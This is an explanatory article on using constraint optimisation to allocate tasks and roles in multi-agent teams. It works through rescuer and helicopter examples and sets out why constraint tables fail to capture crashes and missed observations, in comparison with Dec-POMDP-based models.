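# Constraint optimisation for allocating tasks and roles in multi-agent teams, and its limits under uncertainty

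## How a team's allocation becomes a constraint problem

Constraint optimisation is a way of making many linked decisions at once. Each decision becomes a variable with a short list of possible values, each rule or preference about combinations of values becomes a constraint, and a search algorithm looks for the combination with the highest total reward. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies several programs, robots, vehicles or sensors acting in a shared environment, use it to decide which team member does what. *Distributed Problem Solving* (Yeoh and Yokoo, 2012) lists applications including pointing sensors at targets, scheduling meetings, managing power networks and allocating resources in a disaster evacuation.

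The standard form of the model works only if someone can assign a numerical value to every combination before the team starts work. This is impossible for many teams because actions fail and team members do not always notice the failures.

In this literature, an agent is anything that makes decisions as a member of a team. A task is a piece of work that needs one or more agents, and a role is a position in the team that fixes what its holder may do. *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (Nair and Tambe, 2011) describes a simulated helicopter mission in which a scout can only fly forward and secure its route, while a transport waits for a signal that a route is safe before flying. The scouts form three sub-teams, one for each route. An organisation hierarchy is a tree with the whole task force at the top and the sub-teams further down. A task hierarchy is a tree that breaks the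 mission into smaller tasks and marks where all of them must succeed and where one success is enough. Allocation means assigning agents to places in these trees, and reallocation means changing who does what after work has begun.

### Variables, tables and a sum

A constraint optimisation problem (COP) consists of variables, domains and constraints. The variables x₁, …, xₙ are the decisions to make. The domain of a variable is the finite set of values it may take. A constraint is a table or function over some of the variables, and it gives a number, here a reward, for each combination of values that those variables can take. A complete assignment picks one value for every variable, and its worth is the plain sum of the constraint rewards:

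F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₖ(x)

Each fᵢ depends only on the variables it covers. Solving the COP means finding the complete assignment with the highest F. Many papers, including the survey *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2016), minimise the sum of costs instead. Negating every value converts one version into the other.

Many constraints in a COP are soft, meaning that they make some combinations better than others without ruling any out. A hard constraint forbids some combinations. In a problem with rewards, a forbidden combination gets a reward of minus infinity, so no gain elsewhere in the sum can make up for it. Fioretto and Yeoh (2018), in *AI Buzzwords Explained*, give an example with a single hard constraint and no soft ones. Four homes each have an appliance that uses either 0 or 2 kilowatt-hours, and the energy provider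 caps the total at 4. The constraint covers all four variables, allowing the 11 assignments with at most two appliances on and forbidding the other 5.

### Three rescuers, worked in full

Suppose three rescuers must each choose between a fire and a flood. Each rescuer's choice is a variable, x₁, x₂ or x₃, with the domain {fire, flood}. What rescuers 1 and 2 achieve depends on both their choices, and the same goes for rescuers 2 and 3. Rescuers 1 and 3 do not affect each other directly, so there are two constraints. In the table below, the choice of the lower-numbered rescuer comes first.

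| Choices | Reward, rescuers 1 and 2 | Reward, rescuers 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| fire, fire | 8 | 1 |
| fire, flood | 3 | 6 |
| flood, fire | 4 | 5 |
| flood, flood | 2 | 2 |

There are only eight complete assignments, so one could calculate the total for each. Sending all three rescuers to the fire, for instance, gives 8 + 1 = 9. But there is a shorter method that also works for larger teams.

If rescuer 2 is assigned to the fire, the other two choices are independent, because each constraint has only one open variable. Rescuer 1 adds 8 at the fire or 4 at the flood, and rescuer 3 adds 1 at the fire or 6 at the flood, so the best total is 8 + 6 = 14. If rescuer 2 is assigned to the flood, both of the others do better at the fire. Rescuer 1 adds 3 there rather than 2, and rescuer 3 adds 5 rather than 2, for a total of 8.

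| Rescuer 2 | Best choice for rescuer 1 | Best choice for rescuer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire | fire (8) | flood (6) | 14 |
| flood | fire (3) | fire (5) | 8 |

So fire, fire, flood wins with 14. The runner-up, flood, fire, flood, earns 10.

A hard constraint can change the answer without changing the method. If rescuer 3 has no boat, a constraint on x₃ alone assigns 0 to fire and minus infinity to flood. The best total with rescuer 2 at the fire drops to 8 + 1 = 9, while the best total with rescuer 2 at the flood stays at 8, so all three rescuers now go to the fire.

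### The constraint graph, and why the general problem is hard

The shortcut depends on the shape of the constraint graph, which has a node for every variable and an edge between any two variables that share a constraint. For the rescuers, the graph is a line, 1–2–3, so once rescuer 2's choice is fixed, the choices for rescuers 1 and 3 can be made independently. A line of twenty rescuers would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, complete assignments, but only nineteen tables of four entries each. Working along the line one rescuer at a time takes little more than reading each of those 76 entries.

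Adding a table for rescuers 1 and 3 turns the line into a triangle, so fixing rescuer 2's assignment no longer separates the other two. Yeoh and Yokoo work through such a triangle, in which three wireless access points must pick channels that do not interfere. Their method removes one variable at a time. For every pair of channels for the first two access points, it finds the lowest-cost channel for the third and enters that cost in a new table over the first two. This is easy with three variables, but in a dense graph the new tables cover more and more variables, and a table over k two-valued variables has 2ᵏ entries.

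Nobody knows a method that avoids such growth in every case, because the general problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Modi (2003) proves this in *Distributed Constraint Optimization for Multiagent Systems* using the problem of whether a graph's nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. This colouring problem is among the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check. Each node becomes a variable with the three colours as its domain, and each edge becomes a constraint with a cost of 1 if its two ends match and 0 if they differ. A proper colouring exists exactly when some assignment has a total cost of 0, so a fast algorithm for every COP would also solve every such colouring problem quickly.

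Modi's proof assigns all the nodes to a single agent, so the difficulty lies in the combinations themselves and would remain even if the agents didn't need to communicate. The proof concerns the worst case, and particular cases can be easy, as the line of rescuers shows.

### Giving each variable an owner

A distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP) is a COP in which each variable belongs to an agent, and the agents find the assignment by exchanging messages. The formal definition adds a set of agents and a map from variables to agents, with every agent owning at least one variable. Only a variable's owner sets its value. Under the usual assumptions, which Fioretto and colleagues spell out, an agent knows only the constraints that involve its own variables and exchanges messages only with its neighbours, the agents with which it shares a constraint. Many papers simplify further by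 giving each agent exactly one variable, and then use "agent" and "variable" more or less interchangeably.

The rescuers can solve their problem this way without a headquarters. Rescuer 1 tells rescuer 2 the best reward available from their shared table for each of rescuer 2's choices, which is 8 for fire and 3 for flood. Rescuer 3 does the same and reports 6 and 5. Rescuer 2 adds the numbers, gets 14 and 8, chooses fire and tells the other two, who then choose fire and flood respectively. Four messages are enough, and rescuer 1 never learns what is in the table shared by rescuers 2 and 3. This is essentially the algorithm that Yeoh and Yokoo describe as DPOP. The number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents, but in dense graphs the messages become enormous, for the same reason that the tables do.

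The DCOP grew out of constraint satisfaction, an older model in which every constraint is either true or false and a solution must meet all of them. *Distributed Constraint Satisfaction for Formalizing Distributed Problem Solving* (Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues, 1992) proposed treating cooperation among agents as this kind of problem. *The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues, 1998) explained why agents should not just send everything to a leader. Sending messages adds overhead, agents may have to translate their internal rules into a common format first, and some of the information may be private. But true-or-false constraints are of little use when no assignment can meet them all, as when there are more targets than the available sensors can track. Modi replaced them with numerical costs, and *An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint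 Optimization* (Modi, Shen and colleagues, 2003) introduced ADOPT, a search algorithm that guarantees the best assignment even though the agents work in parallel, each at its own pace.

### Three usual encodings

The designer of an allocation problem starts from a list of tasks, because a COP does not break a job into tasks. Yeoh and Yokoo assume that each agent already has its own subtask, and they leave the division of a job to a separate line of research, task sharing. The designer still has to decide how to represent who does which task as variables and values. Three encodings are common.

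The rescuer example treats **agents as variables and tasks as values**. This encoding suits agents that can do only one task at a time, because each variable has exactly one value. Tasks that need several agents are harder to encode, because each requires a constraint over all the agents that might help. Modi gives such a constraint for a task that needs four agents. The penalty is zero if all four take part, a quarter of the task's weight if three do, half if two do, and the full weight if only one does, since one agent alone is of no use there.

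**Tasks as variables, resources as values.** The fire is a variable, and its value is a set of rescuers, such as {1, 2}. The designer can now easily control crew size by leaving sets that are too small out of the domain, but double booking becomes a problem. If any set of rescuers is a possible value, the fire and the flood have 8 values each and 64 combinations between them. A hard constraint against sending one rescuer to both places leaves 27. The 1998 article by Yokoo and colleagues describes an early, related encoding for a communication network, in which each task is a variable and its values are the alternative plans for carrying it out, which compete for the same resources.

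An allocation can be modelled with one variable per sub-team, whose value is the number of agents assigned to it. A hard constraint keeps the total within the size of the team. This can make the problem much smaller. Nair and Tambe count 84 ways to divide six identical helicopters among four sub-teams. With a variable for each helicopter, there would be 4⁶ = 4,096 assignments, most of them duplicates that differ only in which helicopter goes where.

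Counting agents instead of identifying them is safe only if they are interchangeable, and the three rescuers are not. Three different assignments put two rescuers at the fire and one at the flood. They have the same head count but are worth 14, 8 and 5, depending on who goes to the flood.

### Chance and hidden events

The solution to a COP is a single assignment. Fioretto and colleagues classify the classical DCOP as static and deterministic, meaning that the problem does not change over time and the effects of actions are certain. Real teams face two kinds of uncertainty that this model leaves out. Transition uncertainty is uncertainty about what an action will do to the world. When rescuer 1 sets off for the fire, for example, the bridge on the way may collapse. Observation uncertainty is uncertainty about what an agent will perceive. If the bridge collapses, rescuer 2, who is already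 at the fire, may not hear about it.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models decisions over time when the state is fully visible but the effects of actions are uncertain. It has a finite set of states, a start state and a set of actions. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The solution is a policy, a rule that specifies an action for each state at each time step. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. Nair and Tambe point out that a team can also be modelled as an MDP, provided that every member sees the whole state. The action a is then the joint action of all the agents.

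Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that dates from 2000, dropped the assumption that everyone sees the state. Their model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For a team of m agents it consists of:

- a finite set of states, including a start state;
- a set of actions for each agent;
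- a transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ), in which the next state depends on what all the agents do;
- a set of possible observations for each agent;
- an observation function O(o₁, …, oₘ | a₁, …, aₘ, s′), the probability that the agents receive these observations after their actions have led to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a₁, …, aₘ), which the whole team shares.

Each agent has only its own observations, so its policy must specify an action for every possible history of those observations. With two possible observations per step and three decisions to make, there are seven histories: the empty one, two of length one and four of length two. A joint policy consists of one such policy for each agent. Finding the best joint policy is far harder than solving a COP. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with only two agents.

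A Dec-POMDP with a single step and a known start state reduces to choosing the joint action with the highest reward. If that reward is a sum of smaller tables, each over the actions of a few agents, the problem is a COP.

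## A helicopter team: sub-teams as variables

In 2005 Nair and Tambe compared three methods of allocating roles in their helicopter mission: a COP, an MDP, and a role-based kind of Dec-POMDP. The COP allocation did worst, partly because it left out chance and partly because of the particular rewards in its constraints.

The team has to carry cargo from point X to point Y through enemy territory before a deadline. Of the three routes, route 3 is the shortest and most dangerous, and route 1 is the longest and safest. The transports wait at X until a scout has cleared a route. Enemy fire may bring down a scout, and the transports may not notice that it has been lost. A transport can take over the scouting, but it has to give up its cargo.

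Six helicopters can be split in 84 ways. More scouts give the team a better chance of clearing a route, but scouts carry no cargo. Scouts can protect one another if they fly the same route, but spreading them across routes gives the team a second chance if one route goes badly.

### The team's program

The helicopters follow a team-oriented program, a high-level plan that tells a team what to do and leaves the details of coordination to other software. It has an organisation hierarchy, a task hierarchy and a list of which sub-team does which task. The organisation hierarchy has three levels:

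- Task Force
  - Scouting Team
    - sub-team A, for route 1
    - sub-team B, for route 2
    - sub-team C, for route 3
  - Transport Team

In the task hierarchy, the mission begins with scouting. Once a route is clear, the transports fly along it while any remaining scouts finish their own flights. Scouting succeeds if a scout reaches Y along at least one of the three routes.

The program doesn't specify what happens when a scout crashes. The coordination software handles that. *Conflicts in teamwork* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2005) explains that this software determines who takes on which task and what team members tell each other. The helicopters use a system called STEAM, in which one agent takes over from another if the lost role was critical and its own is not. The last surviving scout is critical, so when it crashes, a transport becomes a scout.

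A developer can write such a program quickly, but it contains no probabilities or rewards, so it cannot identify the best of the 84 splits.

### The constraint encoding

For the COP, Nair and Tambe made each of the four lowest-level sub-teams a variable, with its head count as the value. Four rules set the rewards:

- Each scout earns a reward that depends on the length of its route, with no allowance for failure.
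- Each transport earns a large reward for delivering cargo.
- An assignment with no scouts scores minus infinity.
- An assignment that uses more helicopters than the team has scores minus infinity.

Rewards are proportional to the number of agents, so two scouts on a route earn twice as much as one. Nair and Tambe were interested only in the resulting allocation, so they treated the problem as an ordinary COP rather than a distributed one.

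Let a, b and c be the numbers of scouts on routes 1, 2 and 3, and t the number of transports. If a scout earns r₁, r₂ or r₃ depending on its route, and a transport earns R, the total for an allowed assignment is

F = r₁a + r₂b + r₃c + Rt

Nair and Tambe do not list the amounts, but the answer is the same for any positive amounts in which R is the largest. If an assignment has two or more scouts, turning one of them into a transport raises the total by R minus that scout's reward, which is more than zero. The new assignment still has a scout and uses the same number of helicopters. Since the constraints forbid having no scouts, the best assignment for a team of any size has exactly one, on the route with the largest scout reward, and makes every other helicopter a transport.

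Suppose a transport earns 10 and a scout on route 3 earns 3. With six helicopters, one scout and five transports earn 53, while two scouts and four transports earn only 46. Raising the scout's reward does not help much, because any value below 10 still gives one scout, and any value above 10 makes all six helicopters scouts, leaving none to carry the cargo. At exactly 10, every mixture earns the same total.

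The proportional rewards are therefore at fault, as well as the missing probabilities. A constraint table can hold any numbers, so a designer could make the second scout on a route worth far more than the first. If one scout on route 1 earned 3 and a pair earned 25, the best allocation would use two scouts, for a total of 25 + 40 = 65. It is difficult to know what numbers to enter, but one way to choose them is to calculate expected values beforehand.

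### What happens to the hierarchy

This encoding keeps only the bottom level of the organisation hierarchy, so the Task Force and the Scouting Team have no variables of their own. It also drops the task hierarchy, except for the rule that there must be a scout. That rule is weaker than the one it replaces, because the plan requires a scout to arrive at Y, but the constraint is satisfied if one sets off.

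The limit on the number of helicopters covers all four variables, so every variable in the constraint graph has an edge to every other. With six helicopters and values from 0 to 6, the four variables have 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations, of which the two hard constraints allow 203. A computer can check all 2,401 in an instant. In a bigger organisation, though, a single constraint over every sub-team would remove the sparse structure that makes some COPs easy to solve.

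The designer could have kept the upper level by adding a variable for the size of the Scouting Team. One constraint would make this variable equal a + b + c, and another would keep this variable plus t within the size of the whole team. In a deep hierarchy, each such constraint would cover only a parent and its children. Nair and Tambe did not try this with their COP, although they used the upper level when searching for allocations with their own model.

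### Adding crashes and missed observations

That model is the role-based multiagent team decision problem, or RMTDP. It adds a set of roles to the model in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002). *Role Allocation and Reallocation in Multiagent Teams* (Nair, Tambe and Marsella, 2003) describes that earlier model as identical to the Dec-POMDP. In an RMTDP, agents use some actions to take on a role, such as joining a scouting sub-team, and the others to carry it out, such as flying forward.

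A state consists of the time and each helicopter's role, route, position and whether it is still flying. A transport can become a scout, but a scout cannot become a transport or change sub-team. A transport crashes if and only if it enters an unscouted position. In Nair and Tambe's example rewards, each transport that reaches Y adds 75 and each scout adds 5, while a crash subtracts 50 and a change of role subtracts 10.

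The remaining uncertainty is about the scouts, and it varies by route:

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a scout crashes, per time step | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Chance that a transport sees a live scout | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Chance that a transport sees a crash | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The crash risk also depends on how many scouts are in the same place. Transports may miss things, but they never see a crash that did not happen or mistake a lost scout for a live one.

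Finding the best joint policy for an RMTDP is as hard as it is for a Dec-POMDP, even if each role's behaviour is already fixed. Nair and Tambe avoid this search. The team-oriented program already specifies how scouts and transports behave, and STEAM specifies who replaces whom, so the only decision left is the initial allocation. Each of the 84 splits completes the program and gives one full policy, whose expected reward they can calculate with the model.

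The calculation follows the team forward through every possible crash and observation. Let s be the state at time t, ψ what each agent believes at that point, and a the joint action that the program prescribes for those beliefs. Then

V_t(s, ψ) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) O(o | a, s′) V_{t+1}(s′, ψ′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and joint observations o, and ψ′ is what the agents believe after observing o. In words, the value now is the immediate reward plus the average value of what may come next.

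A belief here is a statement such as "there are no scouts left", not a probability. This reduces computation because different observation histories can lead to the same belief. For example, a transport might see the scout on route 1 crash before the one on route 2, or see them crash in the opposite order. It holds the same belief and takes the same action in both cases, so the calculation can treat them as one. For seven helicopters, this made evaluating all the allocations 12 times as fast.

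Because STEAM is held fixed, the result is the best allocation for a team that uses STEAM's replacement rule, which is not always a good one. Nair and colleagues tested the rule with three scouts on route 2 and three transports, against a benchmark policy that chose the best response to each crash at each time. STEAM came close to the benchmark when crashes were rare or replacements carried a small penalty. After a third crash, however, it always sent a replacement, even when the team could no longer meet its deadline.

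### What the three methods chose

The MDP in the comparison is the RMTDP without missed observations, so the transports notice every crash. The three methods produced these allocations:

| Method | Four helicopters | Six helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| COP | 1 scout on route 3, 3 transports | 1 scout on route 3, 5 transports |
| MDP | 2 scouts on route 2, 2 transports | 2 scouts on route 1, 4 transports |
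| RMTDP | 2 scouts on route 2, 2 transports | 2 scouts on route 1, 1 on route 2, 3 transports |

The COP assigned its only scout to the most dangerous route. With a crash risk of 0.2 per step, a scout has about an even chance of surviving three steps. If the scout crashes and the transports notice, one of them drops its cargo and tries the same job. If they don't notice, they may wait at X until the mission is over. The plan's count of five transports therefore overstates the cargo likely to arrive.

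For six helicopters, the possibility of a missed crash changed the MDP's allocation, even though a transport misses a crash on route 1 only 2% of the time. The RMTDP used a third scout on a separate route as insurance. Nair and Tambe scored the allocations by the expected number of transports reaching Y. The RMTDP did best overall, followed by the MDP and then the COP.

The best allocation depends heavily on the probabilities. When Nair and Tambe removed crashes from the model, the RMTDP search returned five transports and one scout, the same split between scouting and transport as the COP's allocation, so the COP's answer would be reasonable if helicopters never crashed.

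It is not very surprising that the RMTDP came first, because its search looks for the allocation with the highest expected reward in a model, and Nair and Tambe used the same model to score all three methods. They could not run the allocations in the original mission simulator, which was not public and which they could no longer access. The size of the COP's loss is more informative than the ranking, but it was also measured within the model.

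The comparison also changes two things at once, since the COP received no crash probabilities and its rewards were proportional to head count. A COP with a different reward table might have done much better, but Nair and Tambe did not test one. Their result is good evidence against this encoding, which would be a natural choice for a designer, but we can infer little from it about the best a COP could do.

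### Searching through the hierarchy

Evaluating one allocation is slow because the calculation has to follow many possible events. With ten helicopters, each allocation involves about 10,000 reachable states and 100,000 observation histories. Nair and Tambe therefore used the organisation hierarchy to avoid evaluating most allocations.

The method is branch and bound, a standard way to search a tree of choices. The first choice is how many helicopters go to the Scouting Team and how many to the Transport Team, and the second is how to divide the scouts among the three routes. For each first choice, the method calculates an upper bound on the value of any allocation that follows from it. If the search has already found an allocation worth more than that bound, it can skip the whole branch.

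The method uses the task hierarchy to calculate an upper bound for each branch. For the branch with two scouts and four transports, it finds the most the team could earn from scouting, from transport and from the remaining scouts' flights, treating each part separately and assuming the best possible starting point for it. Nair and colleagues give these maximums as 84, 3,300 and 36, so the bound is 3,420. The best allocation in the branch cannot earn more than this, and it may earn less because the three maximums may not be achievable together.

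Their worked example for six helicopters has seven branches:

| Scouts | Transports | Allocations in the branch | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4,167 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3,420 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 2,773 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 1,926 |
| 5 | 1 | 21 | 1,179 |
| 6 | 0 | 28 | 432 |

The search starts with the one-scout branch, which has the highest bound, and evaluates its three allocations. The best has an expected reward of 1,500.12, which rules out the branches with zero, five and six scouts. The search then evaluates the six allocations with two scouts. Putting both scouts on route 1 gives an expected reward of 2,926.08, more than either remaining bound, so the search ends after evaluating 9 of the 84 allocations. The second scout almost doubles the expected reward, whereas it would count as a loss under the COP's proportional rewards.

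The bounds never rule out the best allocation, so the search finds the same answer as checking all 84. In the worst case they rule out nothing, and the time spent calculating them is wasted. In tests with eight helicopters, though, the search was 16 times as fast as evaluating every allocation. A cruder bound, which assumes that no helicopter ever crashes, was faster still because it leaves few events to follow. With ten helicopters, it made the search another 47 times as fast. This bound is safe only where crashes can never increase the reward.

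### When the probabilities are wrong

In practice, nobody would know the crash probabilities exactly. Nair and Tambe therefore gave the RMTDP search wrong values and scored the resulting allocation in the model with the correct values. With six helicopters and the correct probabilities, an average of 3.498 transports arrived. The average stayed the same when the crash rate given for route 1 was anywhere from 15% too low to 10% too high. Beyond that range, the allocation had too few scouts if the rate was too low and too many if it was too high.

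With a 25% error in that rate, 2.554 transports arrived, against 1.997 for the COP. The RMTDP allocations beat the COP throughout the range tested, up to 25% in either direction for both crash rates and observation probabilities. Nair and Tambe conclude that an accurate model is not necessary. That is fair if the aim is only to beat this COP, but the error in one rate removed more than 60% of the gain from modelling uncertainty, reducing it from about 1.5 transports to less than 0.6.

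The published figure of 3.498 arrivals is also puzzling. It should be impossible with the RMTDP allocation for six helicopters, which has three transports, because scouts cannot become transports. Four transports, as in the branch-and-bound example, could produce that number. The wrong-probability test may have used different settings from the main comparison, so it is safer not to combine their results.

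### Fire engines and ambulances

Nair and Tambe ran a second set of tests in RoboCupRescue, a disaster simulator used in an international competition. These tests avoid the main weakness of the helicopter results because a separate program determines the outcome of each allocation. Five fire engines from three stations have to put out two fires, and five ambulances then rescue the civilians trapped there. The team knows that there are five civilians in total, but not how many are at each fire. The engines find this out and tell the ambulances, so the allocation specifies how to divide the ambulances after each possible message.

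Nair and colleagues had earlier tested whether the model ranks allocations correctly, using seven fire engines and seven trapped civilians. In the simulator, the allocation it ranked first saved six civilians, the one it ranked fifth saved four, and one it predicted would do badly saved two.

In the 2005 tests, Nair and Tambe compared the RMTDP with the MDP, with three researchers who knew the simulator, and with RescueISI, their own team's third-place entry in the 2001 competition. RescueISI is a reactive method whose agents respond to what is near them without reasoning about chance, and its ambulances go to the closest civilians. The comparison did not include a COP, so the results cannot show how one would perform in the simulator.

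The methods differed most when there was an 80% chance of four civilians at fire 1 and one at fire 2, and a 20% chance of the reverse. Over twenty runs, an average of 1.54 civilians died with the RMTDP allocation, 1.98 with the MDP and 3.52 with RescueISI. The gaps were smaller when every split of the civilians, from four and one to one and four, was equally likely. Over forty runs, the RMTDP allocation averaged 1.95 deaths and one researcher's allocation averaged 2.55, while another researcher's came close to the RMTDP. Damage to buildings in this setting was about the same for every method.

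The case with four civilians at fire 1 and one at fire 2 shows why the results differed. All three researchers and the MDP matched the ambulances to the civilians, sending four to fire 1 and one to fire 2, but a single ambulance could not save the civilian at fire 2. The RMTDP allocation sent three to fire 1 and two to fire 2. RescueISI sent all five to fire 2, and everyone at fire 1 died. One researcher also sent four of the five fire engines to fire 1, and the engine left at fire 2 could not stop that fire from spreading. As with the scouts, two agents can achieve much more than twice as much as one.

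Modelling uncertainty helped in this simulator, but only with fairly good estimates. Wrong probabilities did more harm here than in the helicopter mission. If the model overstated the chance of fire spreading by 20% or more, the resulting allocation saved no more civilians than RescueISI. A 15% overestimate of how fast the civilians' health would decline had the same effect. An underestimate of just 5% made the search go back to assigning one ambulance per civilian.

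### The cost of the model, and larger teams

People have to build the model by hand, although the conditions in the team-oriented program show which facts the state has to include. The estimated probabilities and rewards come from experts or from data on how the world behaves. In *Evaluating Role Allocation*, a university lecture on the 2003 paper, Sukthankar objected that such models can be hard to create for new problems. She suggested that simulating the effects of different policies might give better results, since the analysis takes a day or so anyway.

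The point about running time applies mainly to the slower versions of the search. Without beliefs or bounds, the search could not finish within a day for more than seven helicopters. With bounds, it could. The rest of her objection is harder to answer. Nair and Tambe suggest estimating the crash probabilities with a simulator, if there is one. A team with a simulator and only 84 allocations to compare could simulate each one many times and skip the model. The model is more useful when simulation is slow or there are too many allocations to try.

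The helicopter tests used up to ten agents, when experiments with Dec-POMDPs often used only two. But ten identical helicopters can be split among four sub-teams in only 286 ways. If every helicopter were different, there would be 4¹⁰ ways, or more than a million. *Two Decades of Multiagent Teamwork Research*, a later review by Taylor, Jain and colleagues from Tambe's laboratory, acknowledges that both DCOPs and Dec-POMDPs often fail to scale to large teams. It recommends planning less in advance and letting agents reason more while they work, as the older team programs did.

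Another way to limit the planning is to give each role its own policy. Capitan, Spaan and Merino (2015) do this for teams of drones in *Role-based Cooperation for Environmental Monitoring with Multiple UAVs*. The drones share what they know about the environment and hold auctions to decide which drone follows which policy, so nobody has to compute a joint policy for the whole team.

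## Why constraint tables leave out failures and missed observations

Nair and Tambe's COP contained no crash probabilities, but its designers could have allowed for crashes when they chose the rewards. A constraint table whose entries are expected values can account for more uncertainty than one might expect, but this approach fails when the team must also choose how to react to what it observes.

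A constraint takes only decisions as input and returns one number, while the functions in a Dec-POMDP also take inputs that no agent chooses. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) takes the current state s, such as "one scout is down", and the observation function gives the probability that a transport sees that the scout is down. Both functions apply at every time step. A constraint has no argument for a state, a time or an observation, so it cannot express an instruction like "if the scout crashes at step 3 and a transport notices, send another".

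Adding the missing facts as ordinary variables does not work. Suppose a designer adds a variable for a scout's fate, with the values "alive" and "crashed". The search maximises the total over all variables, so it will set the scout to "alive".

The probabilistic DCOP, which Fioretto and colleagues define in their survey, avoids this by separating decision variables from random variables, which no agent controls. Each random variable follows a fixed probability distribution, and an evaluator function, such as the expected value, reduces the possible totals to one number. The solution still gives each decision variable a single value, so the risk of a crash can make an assignment less attractive, but a crash cannot trigger a different assignment.

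### Expected values in the table

If a team cares only about its average result, a designer can replace every uncertain reward with its average. Fioretto and colleagues credit Atlas and Decker with showing that this turns a DCOP with uncertain rewards into an ordinary one. The replacement works because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the same event affects several of the rewards.

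Take an invented mission, simpler than Nair and Tambe's. There are six helicopters, of which n are scouts and the rest are transports. Each scout survives with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the transports arrive only if at least one scout survives. The expected number of arrivals is

V(n) = (1 − 0.5ⁿ)(6 − n)

| Scouts | Chance that at least one survives | Transports | Expected arrivals |
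|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 3 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 2 | 1.875 |

Two scouts are best, and solving a COP with these numbers in its table would give that answer. But the table has to cover scouts and transports together. Nair and Tambe's COP added up a separate reward for each sub-team, and no such sum can reproduce the product above, because in a sum a second scout adds the same amount however many transports there are. In this mission, a second scout adds 1 arrival if there are four transports but only 0.5 if there are two.

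If the team always flies all six helicopters, the number of scouts fixes the number of transports, so a designer could write the whole product into a table for the scouts alone. But that table would be wrong if the team gained a seventh helicopter or kept one in reserve.

With three routes, the product involves every sub-team. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the chances of losing a scout on each route, and let a, b, c and t be the head counts as before. The expected number of arrivals is then (1 − q₁ᵃq₂ᵇq₃ᶜ)t, which needs a table over all four variables. Here the larger table adds no edges to the constraint graph, because the limit on the number of helicopters already links all four. In a larger organisation it could add many, because agents that never meet may have to share a table if the same later task depends on their survival.

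Maximising the average is also only one possible goal. Suppose the mission succeeds only if at least three loads arrive. The chance of success is 0.5 with one scout, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three, so three scouts are now best. A single table over the whole team can hold these probabilities too, but a designer cannot get them by adding separate chances for the sub-teams.

### A loss that nobody sees

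One transport could also watch the scouts. If they all crash, it notices with probability d. When it notices, it drops its cargo and scouts the route itself, again with a 0.5 chance of survival. This adds 0.5ⁿ × d × 0.5 × (5 − n) to the expected number of arrivals. The factors are, in order, the chance that every scout crashes, the chance that the transport notices, the chance that it survives, and the number of transports left to follow it.

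| Scouts | Expected arrivals | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 + d | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 + 0.375d | 3.0 | 3.19 | 3.3 | 3.375 |
| 3 | 2.625 + 0.125d | 2.625 | 2.69 | 2.725 | 2.75 |

When d exceeds 0.8, the best number of scouts falls from two to one. A second scout protects the team against a loss that goes unnoticed, and the team needs less of that protection if it can see well.

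A constraint table can also hold these values. The designer calculates them for the actual d and enters them, and solving the COP again gives the best number of scouts. A COP can therefore account for missed observations if someone has already fixed what the team will do after each observation.

The calculation assumed one particular rule, which was to go after seeing a total loss and otherwise wait. Suppose a replacement has to leave before the scouts are due to report, or it will miss the deadline. If the watching transport has seen nothing by then, the scouts may be safe or it may have missed their loss. It has two possible observations and two possible actions, which makes four rules. With one scout, they give:

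| Rule for the watching transport | Expected arrivals | d = 0.3 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never go | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Go only after seeing a loss | 2.5 + d | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Always go | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Go only after seeing nothing | 3 − d | 2.7 | 2.1 |

If d is below 0.5, the transport should always go, which is equivalent to starting with two scouts. If d is above 0.5, it should wait until it sees a loss. Solving a COP whose only variable is the number of scouts cannot reveal this, because its table contains results for only one rule. The designer could add the rule as a variable with four values and calculate a reward for every combination of rule and head count. That would be a valid COP, but its values would include policies, and the number of policies soon becomes unmanageable.

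### Policies as values

An agent that makes T decisions, with |Ω| possible observations between one decision and the next, can face 1 + |Ω| + … + |Ω|ᵀ⁻¹ different histories. With |A| actions to choose from in each, the number of policies for one agent is

|A|^((|Ω|^T − 1)/(|Ω| − 1))

Nair and Tambe give this formula for choosing roles over time, raised to the power of the number of agents. With two actions and two observations, it produces:

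| Decisions (T) | Histories | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A constraint over six agents with three decisions each would have 128⁶ entries, or about 4.4 trillion. The designer would have to calculate the expected reward of a complete joint policy for each one.

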